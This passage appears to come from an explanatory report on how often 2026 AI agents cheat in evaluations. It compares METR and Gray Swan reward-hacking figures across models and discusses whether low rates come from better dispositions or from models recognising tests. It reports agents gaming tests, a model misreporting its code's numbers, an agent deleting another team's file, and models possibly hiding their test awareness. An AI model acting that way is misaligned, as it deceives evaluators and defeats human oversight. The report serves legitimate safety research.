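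Even a perfect separation would not have helped much, because the boat had never learned to race and would have gone back to swerving at random with the input off. An inoculated language model, by contrast, can fall back on honest programming it learned elsewhere. Recontextualization requires even more prior understanding, since it starts from a model that already games less when a prompt discourages gaming.

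GRAFT, by contrast, could in principle work on a classical agent, because any neural network has parameters that a designer can set aside and delete. It would need a monitor that recognizes exploits from actions alone.

### Cheating rates in 2026

Outsiders can judge the combined effect of a company's methods mainly by how often its released models cheat. In June 2026, METR reported that it had detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated on its ReAct agent harness. In September, Rogero concluded that models increasingly cheat on tests.

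METR did not publish the rate, but its estimates of Sol's time horizon show how much the cheating mattered. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
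| count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR's tasks can measure |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement.

In December, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI safety company Gray Swan, gave much lower reward-hacking rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Each figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the rest of the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied at 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, xAI's Grok 4.7 reached 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash came last at 62.8%.

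Differences this large between models on the same test are informative, but the ranking at the top is less certain because the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

METR's record high and Gray Swan's 0.8% five months later concern different models, and METR's result is only a ranking, so together they do not show a fall in gaming. METR ran tasks meant to measure ability, some very long, while Gray Swan describes its scenarios as ordinary tasks. METR's definition covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task disallows. Gray Swan's also includes crossing boundaries, as when an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using. METR warns that the wording of its prompts can also affect the rate.

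The same model can cheat at very different rates in different tests. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments and cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an unfinished benchmark in which Opus 5.5's rate was about 30%. Fable 5.2 tied with Opus 5.5 in Gray Swan's test but cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5 in peralice's benchmark.

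A comparison within one company's tests is better evidence of improvement. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra tried to get around access barriers much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Better behaviour or recognized tests

An agent might cheat less because its disposition has changed, or because it recognizes tests and behaves well in them. Suppose that it recognizes a share $s$ of its tests, and games at rate $g_r$ in those and at rate $g_u$ in the others. The measured rate is

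$$g = s\,g_r + (1-s)\,g_u$$

A measured gaming rate of 0.8% doesn't establish how often an agent games when it doesn't suspect a test. If the agent recognizes none of the tests, its rate is 0.8% everywhere, but if it recognizes 95% of them and never games those, the same measurement is compatible with gaming 16% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test.

peralice tried to separate them by adding one line to a task with a planted opportunity to cheat, stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. So for the newer model, at least in this task, good behaviour depended partly on knowing about the test. peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and varied the line in a single environment, chosen because it was likely to show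 a difference.

A score near zero in this experiment is also ambiguous, because telling a model that it is being tested will change nothing if the model already recognizes the test or if it never cheats.

peralice found another reason for caution. Some of Fable 5.2's runs looked honest at first, and the automated graders that had marked them as cheating seemed to be at fault. In fact the model had misreported the numbers that its code used. A low rate can therefore also mean that reviewers believed a false report.

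A model's statements about being tested don't reliably show whether it recognizes a test. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of being tested far less often than GPT-5.5. Sol may have been worse at recognizing tests, or it may have recognized them without saying so.

Evidence from activations avoids this problem, but Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, described earlier, showed little about how test awareness changed the model's behaviour. cheema argues that it is more useful to measure evaluation invariance, the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Anthropic asks for this in its published principles for Claude, but the audit figures do not measure it.

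OpenAI cautions in its report on GPT-6 Astra that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR also wrote that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection.

A model that has really stopped gaming would also score close to zero. Researchers could check whether test awareness explains a low rate by suppressing the activations associated with it and rerunning the same scenarios, much as Anthropic did with grader awareness in Mythos 5. If GPT-6.2 Astra's rate stayed near 0.8%, recognition of the test would be a less likely explanation. An outside evaluator can't run this experiment through an ordinary model interface, and METR notes that checking whether models have learned to evade monitoring requires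 deep access to a developer's internal systems.
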